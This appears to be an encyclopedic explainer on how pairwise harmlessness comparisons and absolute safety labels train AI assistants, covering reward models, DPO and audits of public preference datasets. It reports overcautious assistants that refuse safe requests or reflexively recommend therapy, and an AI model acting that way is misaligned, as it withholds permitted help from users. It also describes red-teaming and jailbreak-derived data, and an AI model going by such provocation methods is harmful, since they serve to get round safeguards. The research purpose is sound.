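# Pairwise harmlessness comparisons and absolute safety labels in training AI assistants

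## How do raters record that a response is harmful?

Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use people's judgments of their models' responses to train the models further, and many of these judgments concern harm. A rater makes a *comparison* by saying which of two responses to the same request is less harmful, and gives a *safety label* by calling one response, viewed on its own, safe or unsafe. Comparisons rank responses by harmfulness, and safety labels locate the *safety line*, the point in that ranking where a rater begins to call responses unsafe.

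Training uses only the recorded answer, so the format matters. A rater who can only pick one of two responses leaves the same record whether they find both appalling or both fine.

### From a rater's answer to a trained assistant

The usual way to turn such answers into training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts (user requests), and the developers trained GPT-3, a model that continues text, to imitate those answers. The model picks its words partly at random, so the developers could then sample several responses to each prompt. A contractor ranked between four and nine of these responses, which gave six pairwise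 comparisons for four responses and 36 for nine.

From these comparisons the developers built a *reward model*, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. They trained it to minimise the following penalty, averaged over all the comparisons:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the response the contractor preferred, $y_l$ is the other response, and $r$ is the score the reward model gives a response. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two scores into the probability that a person would prefer $y_w$. This kind of penalty, called a *ranking loss*, is large when the reward model puts the two responses in the wrong order, and it shrinks as the preferred response's score rises relative to the other's.

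The last step trained the assistant itself. The assistant answered a prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and an algorithm adjusted the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version that imitated the contractors. This step used 31,000 prompts without human labels, and the reward model's scores replaced the contractors' judgments.

The ranking loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change it. Ouyang and colleagues point this out, and they set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the contractors' written answers averaged zero. Zero on their scale therefore marks the average human-written answer, not the point where harm becomes unacceptable.

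### Three responses to one request

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a rumour that will ruin a colleague. Response A is a vicious rumour full of invented crimes. Response B is a milder insinuation with no specific accusation. In response C, the assistant declines to write a rumour and suggests that the user raise the grievance openly. If the three responses have harm scores of +3, +1 and −2, and the safety line is at 0, then C is safe, while A and B form a *both-unsafe pair*, meaning two responses to the same prompt that each deserve the label unsafe.

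No rater writes these scores down. They stand for how harmful the responses are, and the formats differ in how much of that they preserve. (Some developers train a *cost model*, a reward model for harm whose number rises with the harm, to estimate scores of this sort from raters' answers.)

The simplest format is a *forced choice*, in which the rater must pick one response and cannot answer "tie" or "neither". In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) used forced choices to train Meta's assistant of the same name. They also asked raters how much better the chosen response was, on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". An answer on such a scale is called a *preference strength*.

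In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) at Peking University had raters check each response against 14 categories of harm, including privacy violation, self-harm and animal abuse. They labelled a response safe only if it carried no risk in any category. The raters then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. Separate judgments like these on the same responses are called *decoupled labels*. Helpfulness here means how well a response addresses the prompt, regardless of the consequences, so a careful recipe for methamphetamine counts as both helpful and extremely harmful. By that definition, A is the most helpful of the three responses to the user who wants a rumour.

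A *severity label* records how serious the harm in an unsafe response is. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) used the grades minor, moderate and severe in *PKU-SafeRLHF*.

The table shows what a rater who agreed with the harm scores would enter for each pair. The wording of the preference strengths and severity grades is one plausible reading of the scales.

| Format | Pair A and B | Pair B and C |
|---|---|---|
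| Forced choice on harm | B is less harmful | C is less harmful |
| Forced choice with preference strength | B is better | C is significantly better |
| Safety label | A unsafe, B unsafe | B unsafe, C safe |
| Decoupled labels | A more helpful, B less harmful | B more helpful, C less harmful |
| Severity label | A moderate, B minor | B minor, C has no harm to grade |

In the forced-choice row, "B is less harmful than A" and "C is less harmful than B" have the same form, even though B is a smear and C is a decent answer. A reward model trained only on such comparisons receives just a winner and a loser in both cases.

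More comparisons can show how far apart responses are in harmfulness, but not which ones are unsafe. Suppose a reward model scored the responses at −3, −1 and +2 (the harm scores with the sign reversed, since reward should fall as harm rises). The formula above would predict that 88% of raters prefer B to A and 95% prefer C to B, so the rate at which raters disagree indicates the distance between scores. Raising all three harm scores by 3 would make every response unsafe, and lowering them by 4 would make every response safe, including the invented crimes, but the predicted percentages would stay the same. Preference strengths have the same limitation, because "how much better" is also a question about the distance between two responses.

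Safety labels have the opposite weakness. Raters label both A and B unsafe, so a model trained on labels alone would have no reason to prefer an insinuation to invented crimes. Severity labels rank harms of different grades, but not harms within the same grade, such as two minor ones.

None of these records means much without the rater's instructions. A comparison ranks responses by some criterion, and the record alone does not show which. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, even when a user asked for something potentially harmful, and left the harder design decisions to later work. A contractor who followed that instruction could rank A above C. For the final evaluations, the same team told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which would reverse that ranking.

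A safety label also depends on the developer's guidelines, even though it looks absolute. In the BeaverTails scheme, raters judged the request and the response together, so a good reply to a bad request could still be labelled safe. Response C passes because it steers the user away from the harm. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind asked raters about one rule at a time. Response A might well pass their rule against threatening statements, since a rumour about somebody is not a threat to them, but fail a different rule. A response that follows one rule is therefore not necessarily acceptable. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) instead mostly let Anthropic's raters decide for themselves what counted as harmful.

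### How the formats developed

Some developers were already collecting absolute safety judgments in 2022, although OpenAI and Anthropic trained that year's reward models on comparisons alone. Anthropic's raters picked the *more* harmful response when they were trying to provoke the model. OpenAI's contractors also answered yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it gave harmful advice or denigrated a protected class, but OpenAI did not train its reward model on the answers. For Google's LaMDA, Thoppilan and colleagues (2022) had three crowdworkers assess the safety of every response and used the assessments for fine-tuning. Later that year, Glaese and colleagues trained DeepMind's Sparrow on both kinds of judgment, with one set of reward models for raters' preferences and another model that predicted whether a response broke a given rule. In 2023, BeaverTails and Llama 2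 attached safety labels to the same responses that raters compared, and Safe RLHF, a training method from the Peking University group, used both to train a single cost model. PKU-SafeRLHF added severity grades in 2024.

### What developers disclose

Most of what outsiders know about rating formats comes from those early papers. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed public documentation released up to GPT-5's launch in August 2025 for six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. It scored how well each family's documentation answered ten questions, including how the developer designed the rating task and used the answers, from 0 (no information) to 4 (complete by the standards of open science). Only the developers of GPT, Claude and Llama had ever disclosed high-quality information, and only about their early projects.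 They later disclosed far less detail or none.

His survey establishes that all six families collected comparisons in some form. Absolute judgments are harder to trace. Google's report on the first Gemini models mentions both relative preferences between responses and feedback on individual responses, which suggests both formats, but it does not give the questions or the scales. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3, data workers selected preferred outputs and also evaluated outputs against a broad range of criteria, and the Claude 4 documentation has a similar statement. Anthropic has not made public whether any of those criteria amounts to a safe-or-unsafe label, or whether a reward model uses such a label. The documents for Gemma mention pairs of preferences and little else. Meta described its rating task in detail for Llama 2 and added for Llama 3 that annotators could edit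 the response they had chosen, but for Llama 4 it mentioned only in general terms that it combined human-generated with synthetic data.

The rater may also be a model. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, developers give a language model written principles and use its output in place of human judgments. Chalkidis describes a common arrangement in which a model writes one response under the principles, and training compares that response with an unguided one. This is still a comparison, and nobody needs to ask whether the guided response is good enough. Meta and Alibaba both acknowledge that models produced most of the training data for recent models, though this includes all kinds of training data, not only judgments of harm.

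An AI grader can either compare two responses or label a single one. Touvron and colleagues asked GPT-4 to choose the better of two answers, and on their safety test set its choices matched the human ones 58.1% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. Their own safety reward model reached only 64.5%, so the pairs were hard to judge. For BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues had GPT-4 judge single answers as harmful or harmless. The PKU-SafeRLHF team combined human and AI annotation and reported more consistent labels than in BeaverTails. Developers who use AI graders therefore still have to choose between the two formats, but fewer people outside the companies can see how they make that choice. According to Chalkidis, the documents for Claude 4 and GPT-5 do not explain whether human judgments still enter training, or how.

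He offers several explanations for the silence. Companies may be guarding a competitive advantage, their reports may now focus on reasoning and new capabilities, they may have nothing new to report about human feedback, and AI feedback may have replaced much of it. He says these are conjectures, and outsiders have no good way to choose between them.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025), a broader measure, is consistent with this. It reports that the average score of the companies it covers fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data among the most opaque subjects. The index measures transparency in general, not rating formats, and the 2025 edition added new indicators and companies, which may explain some of the fall.

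Published data are even scarcer. Of the six families in Chalkidis's survey, only Claude has a public set of human judgments behind it. Anthropic released that set, roughly 160,000 choices between two responses, with its 2022 work. Anyone outside the companies who wants to study comparisons and safety labels on the same responses has to use academic collections such as BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, whose responses come from much smaller models than the ones people use.

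## What does a model learn from a choice between two harmful responses?

When a rater compares the vicious rumour (response A) with the milder insinuation (response B), they record only that B is less harmful. What a model can learn from thousands of such records depends on how training turns them into scores.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual method rests on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, and that raters' choices depend, with some randomness, on how far apart two scores are. If $h$ is the harm score, then

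$$P(\text{a rater judges A more harmful than B}) = \sigma(h_A - h_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(h_A - h_B)}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The ranking loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the rater's choice.

This is why shifting every score by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged. The probability is 0.88 whether A and B score +3 and +1 or, after subtracting 5 from each, −2 and −4. With the safety line at 0, the second set of scores puts both responses on the safe side, despite the invented crimes.

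Collecting more comparisons doesn't help. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, given enough comparisons, the estimated scores converge on the true ones, but only up to an additive constant. According to the survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), statisticians commonly set this constant by making all the scores sum to zero or by assigning zero to one chosen item. Both methods fix the scores without using anyone's judgment of what is acceptable.

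For AI assistants the problem is slightly worse, because raters compare responses to the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) noted in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two sets of scores predict the same choices if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. The free constant can therefore differ from prompt to prompt. They also mention that earlier developers shifted their scores to average zero on each prompt. If A and B were the only responses to the request for a rumour, that convention would put A at +1 and B at −1. B would then be on the safe side of zero only because it is less harmful than A, even though both are smears.

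### Training the assistant directly on pairs

Rafailov and colleagues' own contribution was direct preference optimization, or DPO, which skips the separate reward model and adjusts the assistant on the pairs themselves. In place of a reward model's score, each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has an implied reward:

$$s(y) = \beta\big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the assistant in training gives the response, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a frozen copy from before this training gives it. The constant $\beta$ controls how closely the assistant stays to the frozen copy. The implied reward is positive if training has made the response more likely and zero if the response is as likely as before. DPO thus has a zero point of a kind, but it is set by how likely the response was before this training,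 whether the response is good or bad.

DPO puts these implied rewards into the ranking loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)$$

The loss again depends only on a difference. Suppose the assistant initially gives A, B and C with the probabilities in the top row, and the only training pair prefers B to A. The other rows show three possible results of training.

| | A (invented crimes) | B (insinuation) | C (declines, suggests talking) |
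|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Mostly C | 5% | 20% | 75% |
| Almost always C | 2% | 8% | 90% |
| Almost never C | 19% | 76% | 5% |

A and B were equally likely before training, and B is four times as likely as A in all three results, so the loss is identical. An assistant that smears the colleague 95% of the time fits this both-unsafe pair exactly as well as one that does so 10% of the time. The pair favours B over A but doesn't indicate that the assistant should avoid writing B.

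Which result occurs depends on the details of training. Rafailov and colleagues showed that each step of DPO pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the dispreferred response down, with larger steps for pairs that the assistant currently ranks wrongly. When both responses are unsafe, this pushes the assistant towards writing the preferred one, which here is the insinuation.

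However, training can also make the preferred response less likely, as *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) shows. The loss can still fall when this happens, provided the probability of the dispreferred response drops by a larger factor. The lost probability then goes to other responses. The paper's simplest experiments trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, while "Yes" became more likely.

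They then tried to make Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more reliably by training it on pairs that mostly contained two refusals. Its refusal rate instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They traced the drop to pairs whose two responses were too similar in the model's internal representation, and removing those pairs largely prevented it. Since most of the pairs contained two acceptable responses, the experiment doesn't measure the effect of pairs in which both responses are unsafe. But those pairs could cause the same problem, because the training loss is the same and two smears of the same colleague could easily be as similar as two refusals.

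### How Anthropic collected its comparisons

Anthropic's HH-RLHF is the best-known public collection of harm comparisons. The "HH" stands for "helpful and harmless". To build it, Bai and colleagues recruited crowdworkers through Mechanical Turk and Upwork and had them chat with language models, most of which had 52 billion parameters. At every turn, the worker saw two responses and continued the conversation with the one they chose. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for assistance and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the *red-teaming* task, they tried to provoke the model into something harmful, such as insulting people or helping to plan a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful response.

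Workers could also indicate how strongly they preferred their choice. The researchers dropped every comparison at the weakest setting and counted the rest as wins of equal weight, without ties. The remaining pairs were those in which the worker saw some real difference, including pairs where both responses were bad.

Workers pick the more harmful response, so their choice has to be reversed for training. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), a fuller account of the red-teaming work, describes a preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) that gives lower scores to more harmful responses. If a worker picks A as more harmful, B becomes the preferred response, even if B is also harmful. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues audited a sample of these preferred responses and judged 43.7% of them harmful.

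Bai and colleagues thought the design had limited what their assistant could learn. Each red-teaming conversation continued from the more harmful response, so these conversations got worse turn by turn, while helpfulness conversations got better. They wrote that, beyond the first turn, their models never learned what a sophisticated response to a harmful query might look like, because the data showed only what not to do. They had in mind a "hostage negotiator", an assistant that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the user out of it. Response C is a modest example of this approach.

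The choice of models probably made this worse. About 42,000 of the 44,000 red-teaming comparisons came from the project's first model, which behaved much like an ordinary language model prompted with examples of good dialogue. None came from the later models trained by RLHF, so the harm comparisons did not include any better answers those models gave to harmful requests.

Although many of the preferred responses in the data were harmful, many early versions of the assistant became too cautious. They gave the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive, such as advising users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy or professional help. Bai and colleagues attributed this to how easily an assistant can score well on harmlessness. It probably only has to recognise harmful requests and reply with something like "I can't answer that". In their plots, the assistant's harmlessness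 scores were already in the upper tail of those in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range.

They partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and they recommended that other developers have workers mainly choose responses that improve the conversation. But in early versions of the experiment, workers who were asked to provoke harm while also picking the least harmful response found the task confusing and made errors.

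### When an order is enough

A defender of comparisons can fairly object that the comparison of A with B was never meant to be used alone. Other raters, or the same rater on another day, will compare B with C or A with C. Once C has won those comparisons, the reward model scores it above both smears, and an assistant that maximises the score will move towards C without needing a label that marks B as unacceptable.

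The mathematics supports this. In standard RLHF, the assistant maximises its reward minus a penalty for departing from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues give the solution to that problem:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

The best assistant's probability of giving each response is the starting probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward $r$, then divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. If every reward for a prompt rises by 5, each numerator is multiplied by $e^{5/\beta}$, and so is $Z(x)$, so the probabilities stay the same. The free constant that comparisons cannot determine therefore has no effect on what the assistant should do.

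Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of −3, −1 and +2, and the assistant initially chooses them with probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the formula gives C a probability of 98.9%, B 1.1% and A almost nothing. Adding the same constant to all three rewards leaves these probabilities unchanged, even if it makes every reward negative or every reward positive. The bad responses become unlikely because C has a higher reward, without anyone having to set a threshold for what counts as safe.

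There is evidence from real training that comparisons can make an assistant less harmful on an absolute scale. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic researchers used ratings from separate experiments, in which workers saw one response at a time and rated from 0 to 4 how far they had succeeded in making a model say something harmful. The researchers trained a model to predict these ratings and used it to score assistants on 64 hand-picked prompts. By this measure, an assistant trained by RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons became steadily less harmful, while one trained for helpfulness alone became more harmful. The researchers cautioned that the ratings might not be well calibrated, because workers could differ in how they used the scale.

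Pairs like A and B are also less typical of some newer data. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the typical pair in DPO safety training as a safe preferred response and an unsafe dispreferred one.

The argument depends on two conditions. The first is that raters compared C, or responses like it, with the others. If they only compared A with B, the data are consistent with any score for C, and the reward model has to extrapolate from what it has learned about similar text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, states more generally that the scores a reward model infers are underdetermined outside the coverage of its data.

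The assistant must also start out producing C reasonably often. If the rewards and $\beta$ stay the same, but the assistant initially gives C once in 10,000 times and splits the rest evenly between A and B, the formula gives B (the insinuation) 91%, C 7% and A 2%. The ranking is still perfect, but the penalty for departing from the starting point outweighs what the assistant would gain from C.

Developers can ensure that both conditions hold, but they usually do so with an absolute judgment. SafeDPO, a method described in *Suan* (2026), reverses the preference if the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, and discards the pair if both are unsafe. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) picks the preferred response only from candidates classed as safe, and removes prompts with no safe candidate from the training set. In both cases the training loss is still a pure comparison,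 but the developer has already used a safety line to decide which comparisons the assistant is trained on.

### Where training still needs a zero point

The argument for relying on a ranking of responses applies to an assistant that can produce a good response and only has to maximise one score. Many systems don't fit this description.

In *best-of-N sampling*, a common method, the assistant writes N responses to a prompt and a reward model selects the one with the highest score, even if all N are unacceptable. A system that should decline or hand the user over to a person when no response is good enough needs a minimum acceptable score, which comparisons don't provide.

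Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, tested how often a reward model accepts a winning response that is actually unacceptable. Their experiment was small and did not involve harm. A tiny language model continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier, standing in for human raters, counted positive continuations as acceptable. This simulated rater could reject both responses, which gave the reward model a meaningful zero. Across 1,000 prompts, the number of unacceptable winners that the reward model scored as acceptable rose from 104 with one sample per prompt to 210 with 32, even though the average quality of the winners improved.

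This happens because a reward model makes errors. When good responses are rare, each additional bad candidate is another chance for one to receive a mistakenly high score. Rho and Lee raised the threshold as the number of samples grew, which cut the number of bad winners from 210 to 63 with only a slight loss in average quality. The zero point did not remove the problem by itself, but it gave them a threshold to adjust, which a reward model trained only on forced choices lacks.

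Because a language model can always refuse, a developer could add a standard refusal to every set of responses and fix its score at zero, as statisticians do with a chosen item. This would anchor the scores, but the standard would be strict. Any response slightly more harmful than the refusal would count as unacceptable, including a great deal of ordinary medical or legal advice. The developer would also have to decide that the refusal is acceptable, since no comparison has established it.

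Weighing harm against helpfulness can also require a zero point, but not if the assistant trades one score against the other at a fixed rate, which somebody has to choose. Suppose that A, B and C have helpfulness scores of 3, 2 and 1, and harm scores of +3, +1 and −2. If the assistant maximises helpfulness minus harm, the totals are 0, 1 and 3, and it chooses C. Subtracting 5 from every harm score raises every total by 5, so it still chooses C.

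Subtracting 5 from every score changes the result when training sets a limit on harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) aims to make the assistant as helpful as possible while keeping the harm score from its cost model at or below zero. Under the original scores, only C, the constructive reply, meets this limit. After the subtraction, all three responses meet it, and under this objective the assistant should write A, which is the most helpful but invents crimes. Both sets of scores fit the same comparisons, so Dai and colleagues added a classification loss that uses safety labels to fix where zero lies.

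In practice they applied the condition to the average harm score across responses. During training, they raised the weight on harm while the average was over the limit and lowered it once the average was under. A misplaced zero would make that weight settle too high or too low. Adjusting the weight offers a way to avoid the overcautious assistants that Bai and colleagues ran into, because the pressure to reduce harm can ease once the assistant is safe enough. A reward model built from comparisons alone has no such threshold and keeps rewarding any further reduction in harm.

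The last case is a filter that blocks any response whose score is worse than a set cut-off. Bai and colleagues considered using preference models this way and also warned that the scores are "not directly meaningful". Since the free constant can vary between prompts, a single cut-off might block a slightly tactless birthday poem and let through the milder of two smears.

Real reward models' scores are probably less arbitrary than the mathematics allows, because one network scores every prompt and must reuse what it has learned. Bai and colleagues ran their preference model on a few thousand conversations from another dataset, in which people had labelled each of a chatbot's responses as harmful or not. The responses labelled harmful had significantly lower scores, even though the model had learned only from comparisons. A developer could well build a usable filter from such scores, but would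 need responses that people had judged one at a time, like those in that dataset, to choose the cut-off.

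## How often is the preferred response itself unacceptable?

Researchers have individually checked the preferred responses in several public datasets and found between about 7% and 82% of them harmful. The share depends largely on the prompts and on the model that wrote the responses.

### The audit of HH-RLHF

Chehbouni and colleagues examined Anthropic's harm comparisons, in which crowdworkers provoked a model and picked the more harmful of two responses. The auditors read 400 conversations ending in the less harmful response to develop a set of categories, then sorted a random tenth of all such conversations, about 4,200, into those categories. They didn't challenge the crowdworkers' ideas of harm, and mainly checked whether the assistant refused to go along with the provocation.

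The auditors called only 11.8% of the preferred responses acceptable, meaning that the assistant declined for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by producing gibberish, repeating the question or not understanding it. The remaining 43.7% were harmful. In one conversation, a user posing as a detective wants to frame a homeless man for murder. The preferred response asks whether the user has any homeless friends to choose from, and the rejected response suggests accusing the man of an earlier killing as well. The auditors call this pairing an "illusion of choice".

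The auditors were the only annotators. They read each conversation once, then annotated 400 of them a second time. Agreement between the two readings was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). One annotator found a lukewarm answer about Black Lives Matter harmful, while another found it acceptable. But they labeled 162 conversations harmful on one reading and 170 on the other, so the overall share is more trustworthy than the label on any single conversation.

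They also judged only the preferred responses. The 43.7% figure therefore equals the share of pairs with two unsafe responses only if the crowdworkers always chose the safer response. If a worker made a mistake, the rejected response may have been safe.

### Models trained on these comparisons

To see what a model learns from such data, the auditors trained three older models (GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B) that had not had extensive safety training. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred responses and then applied DPO. They tested the trained models on XSTest, which contains 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that resemble them.

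| Model | Refuses unsafe requests: helpfulness data only | Refuses unsafe requests: all data | Refuses safe requests: helpfulness data only | Refuses safe requests: all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% | 61.2% | 0.1% | 33.7% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.4% | 44.2% | 0.1% | 16.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | 1.0% | 62.5% | 0.1% | 26.0% |

Adding the harm comparisons made all three models refuse far more unsafe requests, even though nearly half of the preferred responses in those comparisons were harmful. This supports the argument that comparisons can push a model in the right direction without any safety labels. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of pairs in which both responses are unsafe, because the auditors never trained a model with only those pairs removed.

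The failed responses seem to have had a clearer effect on the trained models. When asked how to terminate a contract, Pythia trained on all the data apologised and said it didn't understand the question. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's outputs after training on all the data, against 0.1% after training on helpfulness alone. The auditors counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so some of the apparent gain in safety may be feigned confusion.

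The prompts also affected refusals. GPT-2 refused 92% of safe requests that mentioned African Americans but only 20% of those that mentioned older people. Terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harm comparisons than in the helpfulness ones. Dropping every conversation whose prompt mentioned one of 50 identity terms reduced GPT-2's refusal rate on safe requests to 23.2% but made little difference to Pythia's.

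### Counts of both-unsafe pairs

The highest published share of unsafe preferred responses comes from PKU-SafeRLHF. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, wanted pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe dispreferred one for DPO. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, classify both responses in 43,452 pairs. It classified 82.2% of the preferred responses as unsafe and 2.1% of the dispreferred ones as safe, so it classified both responses as unsafe in at least 80% of the pairs. In 16.0% of the pairs, it classified the preferred response as safe and the dispreferred one as unsafe. GPT-4o-mini applied a policy covering dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment, which differs from the dataset's own 19 categories of harm, and human raters might have classified some responses differently.

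*Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a version of PKU-SafeRLHF with over 300,000 pairs, of which 51,166 (at most about 17%) had one safe and one unsafe response. It doesn't state how many of the others had two safe responses and how many had two unsafe ones. In preliminary experiments, adding both of these groups to the training data made a safety reward model worse on the researchers' own test set. The researchers read some of the pairs and found little difference in safety between the two responses, which may have added noise. They don't report the size of the drop or separate the effect of pairs with two unsafe responses from that of pairs with two safe ones.

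For BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues report labels for single responses: 55.4% unsafe in the larger version of the dataset, which has 361,903 pairs. This leaves the share of both-unsafe pairs wide open. If every response appears in equally many pairs, then

$$u = b + \frac{m}{2}$$

where $u$ is the share of unsafe responses, $b$ the share of both-unsafe pairs and $m$ the share of mixed pairs. With $u$ at 55.4%, $b$ could be anything from 11% (if no pair is both-safe) to 55% (if no pair is mixed).

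Chehbouni and colleagues narrow this down by reporting that BeaverTails raters considered 45% of the preferred responses harmful. If raters never preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, then both responses were unsafe in about 45% of pairs, only one was unsafe in 21%, and both were safe in 34%. But 45% is also, to the nearest percentage point, the share of all BeaverTails responses labelled *safe*, so they may have mixed up the two numbers, which makes this the weakest of the three estimates.

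### Why the share varies so much

Ji and colleagues set out to collect harmful material for PKU-SafeRLHF. They used a language model to write most of the prompts, and asked it for versions ranging from minor to severe harm. The responses came from Llama base models that the team had trained to follow instructions using Alpaca, a public dataset. The team avoided chat models, partly so that other researchers could see exactly what training the models had received. A model that has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse will often comply with a harmful request in both of its answers.

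The average rate of unsafe responses isn't enough to predict how many pairs are both-unsafe. Suppose a model gives unsafe responses half the time, and the two responses to each prompt are sampled independently. If every prompt carries the same 50% risk, a quarter of the pairs will be both-unsafe and half will be mixed. If instead half the prompts carry a 95% risk and the other half 5%, both-unsafe pairs rise to 45% and mixed pairs fall below 10%. Real prompts vary widely in how often they lead to unsafe responses, which may be why mixed pairs are scarce in PKU-SafeRLHF.

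The share can be much lower with different prompts. In the single-turn part of HH-RLHF, the same GPT-4o-mini judge found only 6.6% of the preferred responses unsafe. This doesn't contradict the audit. Kumar and colleagues say the losing response there was the less *helpful* one, so their sample probably includes many of the helpfulness comparisons, where people asked about things like cooking and holidays. In Meta's safety data for Llama 2, which came from a different model and different prompts, both responses were unsafe in 35% of pairs.

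Developers can also choose the share of pairs in which both responses are unsafe. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia generated candidate responses with five open-source models and filtered them with a safety classifier. For each harmful prompt, it paired a safe response with an unsafe one, often obtained with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each safe prompt, the losing response was an unnecessary refusal. Apart from the classifier's mistakes, no pair has two unsafe responses. PKU-SafeRLHF's 82% therefore can't be taken as typical of safety training today.

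### When clinicians choose the better answer

The datasets so far relied on crowdworkers or hired annotators. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experts' preferences are a better guide to safety, using medical questions. More than 736 clinicians made 26,804 comparisons between answers from 13 models, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy, where −2 means dangerous or materially misleading, and −1 means that the answer could mislead or omits something important.

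The researchers then checked how often a clinician's choice agreed with the same clinician's ratings, which was possible for 5,168 comparisons, about a fifth of the total. They report how often the preferred answer was rated lower than the other, and how often it was rated lower or the same. The difference between the two figures is the share of equal ratings.

| Criterion | Preferred answer rated higher | Both rated equal | Preferred answer rated lower |
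|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

The paper's headline figures combine the last two columns. Depending on the criterion, the preferred answer had no safety advantage in 39.0% to 46.0% of choices, and in 19.8% it had no advantage on any available criterion. Most of these were ties, and the preferred answer was rarely rated worse. When a clinician gave the two answers different harmlessness ratings, the preferred answer was the safer one 93% of the time. When the accuracy ratings differed, the preferred answer was the more accurate one 97% of the time. The same person gave both the ratings and the preference and may have wanted them to agree, so these percentages could make the comparisons look more reliable than they are.

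If two answers tie at +2 on harmlessness, the clinician can sensibly choose the clearer one and the preferred answer is acceptable, but if they tie at −2, either choice is dangerous. The paper doesn't separate these cases, so its 46.0% figure is not an estimate of how often the preferred answer was unacceptable.

The results for whole models come closer to answering that question, but they cover all of a model's rated answers, including those that lost. GPT-OSS 120B, the most preferred model, received a harmlessness rating of −1 or −2 in 18.0% of cases. The rate was 7.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the second most preferred, and 6.8% for Llama 3.3 70B, which ranked second to last among the twelve models in the table. Across those twelve, preference rank is almost uncorrelated with this rate, although the rank correlation in one of the paper's figures is −0.64.

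These rankings are hard to interpret because the models did not all receive the same cases. Only models that could read images received the electrocardiograms, where 86.9% of answers failed on accuracy, so a model could look dangerous because its cases were harder. Comparing choices with ratings avoids this problem because both answers responded to the same case.

Elhassan and colleagues also asked what drives the clinicians' choices. A statistical model that used only the harmlessness and accuracy ratings fit those choices about as well as one that used only length, clarity and completeness (a pseudo-R² of 0.55 against 0.59, where higher is better). They conclude that presentation matters slightly more than safety. But the two sets of features overlap heavily, since combining them, along with signs of refusal, raises the fit only to 0.73. Completeness also affects safety, because an answer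 that leaves out a warning sign can hurt a patient.

To fix this, they reversed a clinician's choice whenever the losing answer had a higher harmlessness or accuracy rating, then ranked the models again. This corrects choices that contradict the ratings, but one of two equally dangerous answers still wins.

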